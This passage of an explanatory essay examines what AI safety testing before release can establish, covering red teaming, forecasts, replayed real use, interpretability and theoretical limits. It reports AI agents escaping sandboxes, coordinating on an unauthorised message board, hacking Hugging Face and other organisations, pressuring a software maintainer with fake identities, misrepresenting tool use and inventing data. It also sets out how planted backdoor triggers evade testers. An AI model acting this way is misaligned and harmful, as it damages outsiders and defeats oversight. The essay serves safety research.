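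Many failures probably go unnoticed. Anthropic found its incidents only because a competitor's disclosure prompted it to look, and its first search missed one of them. NHTSA began with a single news report and judged that similar incidents had likely happened earlier, given how far Waymo's cars had driven. The bus in the January incident had cameras to record passing vehicles, and a district without them would probably have counted fewer violations.

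Collections of incident reports make testing look worse than it is, because companies seldom publish long investigations of releases that went well. Developers also choose which incidents to describe and what lessons to draw from them. OpenAI presented its long-running model as support for releasing systems gradually, while Anthropic cited its incidents as a reason to pace AI development. Both may be right, but each company drew a lesson that suited a policy it already favoured.

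Even a full count of failures would need a suitable denominator to give a useful rate. Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The review covered runs in which the company thought Claude could have reached the internet, but most of them probably did not combine a real connection with an exercise that the model could not solve. Anthropic built its later simulations to include such conditions, and Mythos 5 had an 82% rate of severe harm in them. Neither figure gives the harm rate in ordinary use, where Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely because users are not asking the model to carry out a cyberattack.

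The Waymo figures have the same weakness. Waymo linked 12 citations to the defect over about seven weeks, when its fleet was driving roughly two million miles a week. That is about one citation per 1.2 million miles, but the relevant denominator is the number of times a car met a stopped school bus, which Waymo has not published. A system can also be safer than people on average and still have a fault that its tests should have caught. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* quotes a reply in which Waymo said that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes injuring pedestrians than human drivers did.

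### Poor testing or a limit of testing?

A critic could accept the facts of these cases and still reject the thesis, because a failure that competent testers would have caught is evidence of poor testing, and the remedy is better testing. One way to sort the cases is to ask whether the developer knew of the risk before release or could have found it with a simple check. The answer has to be based on what people knew at the time, because after a failure it is easy to describe a test that would have caught it.

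By that standard, the sycophantic update was mainly a case of poor testing. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Its staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for a while, and its researchers were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots. Yet none of the evaluations it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also overrode a warning from its expert testers, which it later called the wrong decision, so the failure lay partly in how the company weighed its evidence.

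The first Waymo failure also looks foreseeable, because stopping for a school bus is a basic legal duty and the feature that caused it was designed with school buses in mind. Ordinary driving could still have missed the fault. If citations captured every instance, a one-million-mile test would have had about a 43% chance of encountering none. But Waymo could have staged encounters with stopped buses on a test track or in simulation. By the rule of three, about 300 such encounters would very probably have revealed a fault that occurred in at least 1% of them. We don't know how often the fault occurred per encounter or whether Waymo ran such tests before the August release, so we can't reach a firm verdict.

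The violations after the update are harder to attribute to a lack of foresight, because by then Waymo knew which behaviour to look for and had validated a fix. If the later violations had the same cause as the earlier ones, that validation was inadequate. They may instead have had other causes, such as mistakes by remote assistants, in which case Waymo had fixed one fault while others still produced the same result. NHTSA's query is meant to establish the causes.

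The open internet connection in Anthropic's incidents was foreseeable. Anthropic lists simple precautions that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, including checking every route to the internet before the exercises began. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher quoted in Nolan's *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (2026), was concerned that the tests seemed to lack real-time monitoring. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is how well the models' behaviour matches what their developers intend.

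After investigating further, Anthropic concluded that the models had also behaved recklessly and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Its audits might have detected this. Earlier reports on its models had described milder forms of both behaviours, and Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them on tasks designed to teach it appropriate limits. The version trained without these tasks did slightly worse on the alignment evaluations, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between training runs. Anthropic released that version because staff found it much more usable. The company now considers removing the tasks a mistake.

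That decision shows that a test can measure roughly the right thing and still be too weak to change a decision. After the incidents, Anthropic wrote 12 scenarios and used them to score models for biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where lower is better. Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, while a version trained on a wider range of practice tasks averaged about 2.8. A suitable test could therefore detect an effect of the wider training, but Anthropic wrote it only after learning what to look for.

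The exact combination of conditions would have been harder to foresee than each condition alone. Suppose an evaluator lists 20 conditions that might affect a model, such as an impossible task, a misleading instruction or a broken command for giving up. These form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and each combination needs enough runs to reveal an uncommon failure. With enough effort, the evaluator could test many of these combinations, but not any that include a condition missing from the list.

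OpenAI's long-running model comes closest to showing a limit of testing. OpenAI could have predicted that longer tasks would give a model more chances to do harm, and could have run longer tests. But earlier models had stopped when they met a restriction, so their behaviour gave little indication of how this one would try to get past restrictions. OpenAI did not publish enough about its original evaluations to show whether more thorough ones would have found the same problems.

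The critic is therefore largely right about the sycophantic update and the open internet connection, and may be right about Waymo's August release. Better tests would probably have prevented some of the harm in these cases. But before releasing a system, a developer has to judge whether its own tests have similar gaps, and it can't tell from a clean result. Anthropic has since added an impossible exercise with mixed signals to its pre-release tests, and it expects that other gaps remain.

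## Could better tests close the gap?

The office agent's 3,000 scripted tasks are a weak form of testing. Evaluators now have stronger methods that get more evidence from each trial, draw tasks from real use or examine the model itself. Some mathematical results from 2026 show limits on what such methods can achieve, but those results depend on assumptions that good tests can sometimes avoid.

### Red teaming that separates safe from unsafe

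A skilled attacker might expose in an afternoon a rare flaw that a fixed list of tasks would usually miss. Kaur extends the likelihood ratio for a clean result to cover such attackers. Let q₁ be the probability that a red-team campaign draws out harm if the model is unsafe, and q₀ the probability that it does so if the model is acceptable. If n independent campaigns all fail, they multiply the odds that the model is unsafe by

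[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, a single failed campaign cuts the odds to a ninth of what they were. An evaluator using fixed prompts to tell a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05% would need about 4,400 clean results in a row to get equally strong evidence.

This advantage comes from the gap between the two rates. If q₀ were 85%, five failed campaigns would provide slightly less evidence than one does when q₀ is 10%. If both rates were 90%, a failed campaign would provide no evidence, because attackers would succeed equally often against either kind of model. An attack success rate, a common way to report red teaming, therefore does not show how much evidence a failed attack provides.

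Kaur chose these rates as illustrations, and real ones are hard to obtain. To measure q₁, evaluators need a reference model they know is unsafe, so they can see how often a campaign exposes it. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the resulting rate. Measuring q₀ is even harder, because it requires a model known to be acceptable. Evaluators also have to count each campaign as one trial, even if it includes a hundred attempts, because the attempts build on one another. If the model under test hides its behaviour when it recognises a test, but the reference model does not, the measured q₁ will be too high.

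Anthropic set out to build an automated system that could find ways round its safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for such discoveries. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it met this goal in October 2026, after a comparison with bounties on its safeguards against biological weapons. This is good evidence that automated red teaming can be strong, but the comparison ranks one group of attackers against another, so it does not provide q₁.

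Also, a failed campaign would suggest only that a determined attacker cannot easily make the office agent misdirect a payment, whereas the developer's promise is about how often the agent will do harm across 200,000 mostly ordinary tasks a day. An attacker may find failures that are too rare to matter in practice, or miss common ones by looking in the wrong place.

### Forecasting from near misses

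An evaluator who records only whether each response was harmful can miss risky queries, because a model may answer a query safely in the test but give a harmful answer to the same query one time in 1,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. They measure it for every query in a small test and use the highest values to estimate the highest probability in a much larger set.

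The forecast relies on a regularity in the extremes of many distributions. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches. For large n, −ln Q(n) tends to shrink by the same proportion each time n grows tenfold. If the riskiest query in 100 has a 0.01% chance of producing harm and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 0.1% chance, −ln Q(n) has shrunk by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. Shrinking it by another quarter gives a forecast of about 0.56% for the riskiest query in 10,000, and doing so again gives about 2.1% for the riskiest in 100,000. Evaluators could therefore use a test of 1,000 queries to predict a query that produces harm one time in 50, even if they had seen no harmful response.

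Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. In most experiments, they measured the chance that a model would produce one particular harmful answer. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, they sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the riskiest query would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

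A tenfold error is large for the office agent, since it is the difference between two and 20 harmful actions a day. The method also fits its line to only the ten riskiest queries, so a different sample can change the forecast. Jones and colleagues tested the method on sets up to 1,000 times larger than the original test, although they expect it to work on even larger ones.

Evaluators may have to sample each query hundreds of times to measure small elicitation probabilities. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reduces the number of samples needed by drawing them from a copy of the model that researchers have steered towards harmful answers. The researchers then weight each answer to correct for the steering, a technique called importance sampling.

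Neither technique can compensate for a test that uses the wrong kinds of tasks. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution and differ only in number.

### Tests built from real use

OpenAI has found a way to get more representative tasks. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take a random sample of recent conversations with an older model, remove the last reply from each and have the new model write its own. Automated graders count the misbehaviour in these replies, and the researchers use the count to forecast the new model's misbehaviour after release.

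The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations to forecast 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, and made similar forecasts for earlier models in retrospect. They fixed the GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before they looked at the results from real use.

| Question | Simulated deployment | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| How often did it predict the direction of a change of at least 1.5 times? | 12 of 13 cases | 7 of 13 for OpenAI's set of difficult prompts |
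| For how many kinds of misbehaviour was it closer to GPT-5.4's real rate? | 11 of 20 | 9 of 20 for assuming no change from the previous model |
| How often did GPT-5.2 classify the transcripts as tests? | 5.1% | 5.4% for real use, 99% to 100% for traditional tests |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts had a median error of a factor of 1.5. But on average across the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that it would misbehave as often as its predecessor. They did better than that assumption on 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most need forecasts for these kinds, but nobody knows beforehand which rates will change that much.

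The worst forecast was wrong by a factor of 21. It concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software rather than to changes in what users asked. They calculate that if the simulated software had matched the real software, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so better engineering could make forecasts much more accurate.

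Calculator hacking also provides the best evidence that replays can find failures nobody thought to test for. It first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later ran an automated audit on a simulated deployment of that model, and the audit found the behaviour without an evaluator having to list it first. However, this was only one case, and the behaviour was fairly common.

Agents are harder to simulate because their tools affect the outside world. If an unreleased office agent worked on a live mailbox, it could send payments that its developer was trying to prevent. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model imitate the tools. They gave it the original record of each task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool results and read-only access to outside services. They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. When another model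 compared a real trajectory with a simulated one and had to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the model imitating the tools didn't have those aids, the figure was 11.6%.

In this setting, GPT-5.4 misbehaved at similar rates in replays and in real work. That is encouraging, but the replays tested a model already in use, whereas the successful forecasts for new models come from chats.

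Outside evaluators rarely have access to private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) considers public collections as a substitute. Forecasts from one such collection, WildChat, were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The result is useful to chatbot auditors, but nobody has yet shown the same for agents.

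Evaluators can also build tests from incidents. OpenAI wrote new evaluations after its long-running model's failures, and it reports that improvement on them led to safer behaviour in real use, though it gives no figures. It also added new safeguards and replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. These tests are realistic because they are based on real events, but someone has to notice an incident before it can become a test.

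The developer of a first office agent has no records from an earlier agent to replay. The developer could use mail that human clerks had handled and learn a good deal about real invoices and suppliers, but the mail would not show how suppliers respond to an agent.

### Long tasks in real settings

Some evaluators test agents in real settings. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, use the term "open-world evaluation" for testing an agent on a small number of long, messy tasks, usually in real settings. People may step in when the agent meets an incidental obstacle, and evaluators study the record of its actions as well as the outcome.

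In the researchers' own first experiment, an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 had to create a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. However, the agent could not find login details the researchers had already given it, and it invented a phone number for Apple's review form instead of asking for the right one. The researchers did not notice the invented number at first.

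A scripted task might well have left out the phone number, because its writers would have been thinking about the app. Real people also behave in ways that test writers don't expect. In an earlier experiment that Kapoor and colleagues describe, staff at the Wall Street Journal persuaded a Claude agent that was running a small shop to give away all its products.

These experiments are much better at revealing kinds of failure than at measuring rates. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, one clean run supports an upper limit of 95% on the harm rate. The app cost about $1,000, almost all of it spent on checking whether Apple had approved it. Building and submitting it cost $25. At that price, the 300,000 clean runs needed to support the office agent's promise would cost $7.5 million and involve 300,000 real submissions to Apple.

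Kapoor and colleagues told their agent that they were evaluating it. They argue that this matters little for capability, because an agent that publishes an app has shown that it can do so. The argument does not apply to safety, since an agent that behaves well under observation may behave differently when unobserved.

### Looking inside the model

Researchers might be able to tell from the computations inside the office agent's model whether it checks account numbers or only suppliers' names, without waiting for a fraudulent invoice.

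In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey mechanistic interpretability, the research field that attempts this. They see internal evidence as a complement to behavioural tests, which can fail when a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. However, they consider it unclear whether current interpretability methods can deal with the failures that behavioural tests handle badly.

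Two leading interpretability teams have turned to more limited goals. Anthropic's team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now gives more weight to work that could help with safety within 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Partial methods can still improve a test. For example, steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 brought out misbehaviour that Anthropic's ordinary tests had not.

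The need for such methods is growing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Evaluators who rely on its written reasoning will therefore see less of how it reached its decisions.

### What outputs alone cannot reveal

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves limits on what testers can learn from a model's outputs alone. The proof compares a safe model with one that becomes harmful under a certain condition, such as when an email thread switches language partway through. Otherwise, the two models produce identical outputs.

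Let ε be the share of test inputs that meet the condition and δ the larger share of real inputs that do. L is how much the harm rate rises when the condition holds. A passive tester draws m inputs at random from the test distribution, and the chance that none of them meets the condition is (1 − ε)ᵐ. If none does, the results fit both models equally well, but the models' harm rates in use differ by at least δL. Any estimate must then be wrong for at least one of them. Srivastava proves that, for whichever model the tester's method handles worse, the expected error is at least

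(δL / 4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

In one case, the condition holds in one test input in 100,000 and in 5% of real inputs. The unsafe model always does harm when the condition holds and never does otherwise, so L is 1. After 10,000 tests, the chance that the tester has never seen the condition is about 90.5%, so the expected error is at least 0.0125 × 0.905, or about 1.1 percentage points. With 200,000 tasks a day, that is an error of more than 2,200 harmful actions a day.

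The true minimum error is about twice as high. If the tester has never met the condition, the best compromise is to estimate a harm rate of 2.5%, which is wrong by 2.5 points whichever model is being tested. Srivastava's proof gives a lower bound than this because it uses a looser factor.

More tests reduce the error, and in this case a well-funded developer could run enough of them.

| Tests | Chance of never meeting the condition | Minimum expected error under Srivastava's bound, in percentage points |
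|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90% | 1.13 |
| 100,000 | 37% | 0.46 |
| 300,000 | 5% | 0.06 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005% | Less than 0.001 |

An adaptive tester can choose any input and learn from each result, so Srivastava's proof has to hide the condition better. It scatters the condition at random over all possible inputs, and every input the tester tries has the same chance ε of meeting it. The expected error is then at least

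(εL / 4)(1 − mε)

With the same numbers, this is about 0.0002 percentage points, roughly 5,000 times smaller than the passive bound. It is so small because a condition scattered at random is also rare in real use, where it holds for a share ε of inputs on average. This theorem therefore does not show that a skilled red team would miss a condition that is common in use.

Srivastava's third result shows that the condition that triggers harm can be common in use yet practically impossible for testers to find. It relies on a trapdoor function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. Each input has two parts, and the unsafe model does harm only if applying the function to the second part gives the first. Someone with the key can make every input in deployment meet this condition. A tester without the key could do almost no better than chance at telling the unsafe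 model from a safe one.

The tester must also be unable to compute the function. Otherwise, the tester could choose any second part, calculate the matching first part and set off the harmful behaviour. The result also assumes that trapdoor functions exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. The result describes a real security threat, in which somebody plants a secret trigger in a model and later sends inputs that set it off. It does not describe ordinary changes in an office, such as a new supplier or a new form, because these involve no secret key.

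The last theorem gives the tester a probe, which inspects the model's internals and reports whether the condition holds. Let γ be the probe's accuracy when the condition holds plus its accuracy when it does not, minus 1. To estimate the harm rate in use to within t, with a chance of at most η of missing by more, Srivastava gives a sufficient number of inputs:

m ≥ 18 ln(12/η) / (γ²t²)

If the probe is right 90% of the time in both situations, an estimate within one percentage point at 95% confidence requires about 1.5 million inputs from real use and another 1.5 million from tests.

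Access to real inputs helps more here than access to internals. A tester with real inputs could run the agent on a sample of them and count the harmful actions. By the same kind of inequality that Srivastava uses, a sample of about 18,400 would be enough. The formula also looks too optimistic for very rare conditions, because it relies on test inputs to measure how harmful the model is when the condition holds. In the case above, only about 15 of 1.5 million test inputs would meet the condition, and the probe would mistakenly flag another 150,000. Access to internals could still be very useful for finding a planted trigger, or where nobody can safely run the agent to see what it does.

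### How far the limits apply

Srivastava's theorems concern the worst possible models, and Srivastava acknowledges that typical models may not have hidden conditions of this kind. The theorems rely on the unusual assumption that an unsafe model gives no sign of its flaw until the condition holds. An agent that misreads threads in two languages would probably also make small mistakes with other bilingual emails, which a tester could investigate. Conditions that are rare in tests but frequent in use are much more common. Srivastava's example is a self-driving car whose tests included little snow and whose owner lives in a snowy region.

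The passive bound also assumes that the tester cannot sample real use. If the condition holds in 5% of real inputs, a random sample of 100 has a 99.4% chance of including it. So replaying a small sample of real mail would probably expose a flaw that 100,000 artificial tests could miss. This is the strongest reply to Srivastava's argument, and it is practical, since OpenAI already tests models on samples of real use.

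The reply works only for conditions that were already present when the developer collected the sample. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that passing behavioural tests, however sophisticated, does not logically rule out different behaviour under conditions the tests don't cover. This doesn't show that such behaviour is likely, which depends on how much the conditions change and how the model responds.

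### The office agent after better tests

The office agent's developer could replay 300,000 tasks from real offices with simulated tools, hire people to attack the agent with fraudulent invoices, and supervise its work in one office for a month. If the grader found no harmful actions in the replays, they would support the promise of fewer than one harmful action in 100,000 tasks, as long as the simulation was accurate, the grader was reliable and future tasks were like the recorded ones. Together, these tests would provide far better evidence than the original 3,000 scripted tasks.

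| Limit of the original test | What better tests do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks differ from those in past use | Replays largely remove this limit | Errors in simulated tools, and kinds of work missing from the records |
| Too few trials for rare harms | More replays, forecasts and red teaming shrink it | Harms too rare to forecast reliably |
| The agent recognises the test | Realistic replays shrink it | Recognition that evaluators cannot detect |
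| The agent's actions change what it meets next | Long tasks in real settings shrink it | Few runs, and so little evidence about rates |
| Somebody has planted a secret trigger | Inspection of internals may shrink it | Triggers that neither attackers nor probes find |
| Conditions change after the test | Testers can try the changes they foresee | Changes that nobody foresees |

The simulation would need to be very accurate. If the developer estimated one harmful action in 100,000 tasks and that was too low by a factor of 21, as large an error as in OpenAI's worst forecast, the agent would do harm about 42 times a day instead of twice. OpenAI says that its method cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages, so at the scale of those experiments it could not test a promise of one harmful action in a million tasks.

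Even with a perfect simulation, the records would come from a time before the agent started work. Fraudsters can study how it handles invoices and design new ones to get past it, and its users may give it jobs that they never gave a clerk. The agent could pass all 300,000 replayed tasks and still fall for a trick that fraudsters invented afterwards. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that forecasts would stay accurate after a sudden change in what a model can do.

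## When does deployment begin?

If the office agent's developer supervises it in one real office for a month, that month is both a test and deployment. The agent reads real mail and pays real suppliers, so a mistaken payment costs the office as much as it would after a public release. Events in 2026 showed that a system can hurt outsiders during testing and during training, before its developer decides to release it, although the phrase "pre-deployment testing" suggests otherwise.

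### Harm before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, argues that AI companies and outside evaluators, including METR itself, rely too heavily on tests before public release. These tests suit products like cars and toys, which mainly endanger their buyers. But a powerful AI model can harm the public while it is still inside the company, and a test just before release comes too late to prevent that harm. Thieves could steal the model, or employees could misuse it in secret. Even during training, the model could pursue goals nobody gave it, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to computers outside the company's control.

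Theft is also hard to rule out once a model exists, because someone could steal it even if the company has withdrawn it from the public and stopped its staff from using it. METR compares this with research on dangerous pathogens, which requires strong security long before anyone uses the results.

METR therefore recommends that companies forecast a model's abilities before training it, and avoid building models that their safeguards can't handle. It says they should at least test for dangerous abilities before many of their staff start using a model, and should secure its weights and monitor its use inside the company. METR also wants companies to disclose the dangerous abilities of unreleased models and to protect whistleblowers. It considers pre-release testing probably necessary but insufficient.

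The essay gave no example of an AI system harming outsiders before its release. Eighteen months later, there was a serious one.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that in the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a software weakness and retrieve a hidden answer. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the break-in, but most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

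OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks and switched off the classifiers that block such tasks in its products. The test also lacked the products' standing instructions and automatic review of risky actions. OpenAI monitored models' reasoning in most of its internal coding work, but not in this test. It intended each agent to work alone and without the internet, with access only to a service for installing software, but flaws in that service gave the agents a way out.

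OpenAI's technical report shows that there had been warnings for weeks.

| Dates in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 to 26 May | Left messages for one another during training, and reached the internet | An internal team saw some of this in late May |
| 26 and 27 June | Took control of the software service during an ExploitGym run | An alert led staff to the run, but they advised that it need not stop |
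| 4 to 7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI investigated, made repairs and resumed its hacking tests |
| 8 to 13 July | Regained internet access and broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July |
| 13 to 19 July | Attacked OpenAI's own research systems | An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to start stopping the test |

At Hugging Face, the agents ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. At OpenAI, they gained administrator access to a research cluster, although the company reports no effect on customer data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 agents used an unauthorised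 message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked mainly at the week of the attack, so they did not check the company's account of the earlier warnings or its response.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion, and it removed the attacker from its systems without knowing which model was responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's own alert came two days later, when the agents had been back on the internet for 11 days, and concerned activity on OpenAI's systems. OpenAI connected the two cases only on 20 July, after finding Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored.

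Task difficulty seems to have mattered a great deal. None of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may be impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Anthropic's four incidents in hacking exercises also mostly involved tasks that the models could not finish as intended.

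### Bad security or bad behaviour?

In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts established by the UN General Assembly, accepts that the immediate lesson is about neglected cybersecurity. But the panel is more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and knowingly violate safety instructions. It also warns that stopping this incident does not guarantee that people could stop a more capable system.

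In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the panel treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical mystery, and so neglects corporate liability. The timeline gives their objection considerable support. Two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff traced the June alert to the test and let the run continue. But poor security explains only how the agents got out, not why hundreds of them then attacked another company. Some agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised and went ahead anyway, while others refused to take part.

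OpenAI never planned to release the main model, so no decision about release could have prevented the harm, whichever failure was more important. This supports METR's general argument but complicates its advice to test earlier, because the agents did the damage during a test for dangerous abilities.

The laboratory accident is relevant to the hope that better tests will close the gap between testing and use, because longer, harder and more realistic tests of a capable agent carry risks of their own. A defender of pre-release testing could fairly argue that better laboratory security would have prevented the accident, and that the accident has no bearing on what a clean test result proves.

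### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the research model by 25 July. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding good results, for its latest models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned run was still on hold. In its first statement about the incident, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that stricter controls would slow its research.

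The company is adding separate layers of isolation around its tests and building ways to quickly halt a whole class of tests. It now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in all training and tests where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule addresses the mistake made in June, which better detection alone would not have fixed because staff knew the alert was real.

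OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. This may overstate how well the monitors would work in future incidents, because the company improved its monitoring techniques partly by using what it learned from this one.

### Internet access on purpose

OpenAI tried to keep its agents off the internet, but the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents access. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes hacking exercises on simulated networks. AISI allowed internet access because it wanted to see what models could do with the resources of a capable human attacker, and because the agents needed to download tools. As in OpenAI's test, the classifiers that block hacking were off.

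In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no real-world harm from these actions, but it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were vigilant.

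The overall rate was 8%, but it differed widely between models. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35. The other five models took none in 44 runs, although by the rule of three this is consistent with a rate of up to about 7%. The runs were also not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub that later agents found and used.

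All the agents in AISI's tests had internet access, yet the institute found no unauthorised actions in 112 of the runs. The results therefore do not support the conclusion in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) that agents will improvise harmful tactics as soon as they have the means. AISI cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is outside these tests, or how far the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to think it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task, but other agents went beyond the task even though they had the instructions they needed.

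AISI stopped the tests within an hour of discovering the problem on 28 July, three days after the behaviour had begun. A general security alarm detected the behaviour, because nobody had set up live monitoring for this test. The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

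### Realism and containment

Testing how an agent treats real people requires involving them, and that can hurt them. Suppose the office agent's developer doesn't trust the imitation payment tool and runs 300,000 test tasks with real money. If the agent acts harmfully in 0.1% of tasks, the whole test will cause about 300 harmful actions. If the developer notices the first one and stops the test, there will be only one. But if the developer runs 10,000 tasks a day and takes 11 days to notice, there will be about 110.

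Isolating a test makes it safer only if the isolation holds, and it can also give an agent a reason to break out. On 8 May, during training, OpenAI unintentionally made a task impossible by asking an agent to complete a spreadsheet using online files it could not reach. The agent kept looking for a solution and eventually attacked the software service to try to get to the internet. It probably would not have needed to do this with ordinary internet access.

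Evaluators also have to choose which safeguards to leave on. OpenAI later found that the instructions and harness from its products could make agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. A test without them is therefore much more dangerous than the same task in the product, and greatly overstates how often the product would do harm. But a test with every safeguard on could hide what a model would do if an attacker bypassed them.

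The release date is a poor measure of when people outside the company become exposed to a system. Their exposure depends on what the system can reach, which safeguards are on and how quickly somebody can stop it. An agent working in a carefully supervised office could be safer on all three counts than a more capable agent in a badly contained test.

### Ways to test more safely

Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, proposes two layers of containment. Evaluators can relax controls inside an inner sandbox while an independently enforced outer boundary stays in place. They put imitations of outside services between the two. An agent that breaks out of the sandbox might find a copy of a site like Hugging Face, and the evaluators could watch what it does there without endangering the real site. They would have to stop the run if the agent threatened the outer boundary or reached an agreed limit,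 or if they could no longer monitor it adequately.

Some of these controls can be simple even when the agent is very capable. A network control can block internet connections without analyzing how the agent plans to solve its task. Lu recommends separately checking that each control works, using evidence that neither the agent nor the control can alter. Evaluators also need to be able to stop any work the agent has delegated or scheduled for later. Even then, they may be unable to undo what the agent has already done outside the test environment.

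Lu proposes a design but does not measure how well it works. Evaluators can multiply the two layers' failure rates to estimate how often both fail only if the layers fail independently. They may not, because an agent that can find an unknown flaw in one layer is more likely to find one in the other. OpenAI had tested its sandbox before the incident, but its agents found flaws nobody knew about. Imitation services also have the usual weaknesses of simulations.

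As a compromise, AISI is limiting which parts of the internet agents can reach in its own tests, so that they might still download tools but not contact strangers. Evaluators now have to justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and the institute is adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens. It will also check that agents can solve each task in the intended way, which should give them one less reason to try unintended ones.

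With a limited internal release, a developer doesn't have to simulate real work, and fewer people are exposed than in a public launch. OpenAI released its long-running model this way and paused access when monitoring revealed problems. But METR's argument applies to internal use as much as to testing, because a capable agent inside an AI company may have access to valuable research and to its own weights. A developer therefore needs some evidence of safety before internal release too.

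That evidence is hardest to get for the first test of a new model, when the developer must decide how strong to make the containment without knowing exactly what the model can do. Forecasts and tests of earlier versions can help, but they may not reveal all of the new model's abilities.

The office agent's developer has an easier problem, because a clerk could approve every payment during the first months in a real office. The clerk's corrections would show how often the agent tried to pay the wrong account, at little cost to the office. But at 200 tasks a day, the clerk would need about four years to check the 300,000 tasks that the developer's promise requires.

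## What can monitoring after release establish?

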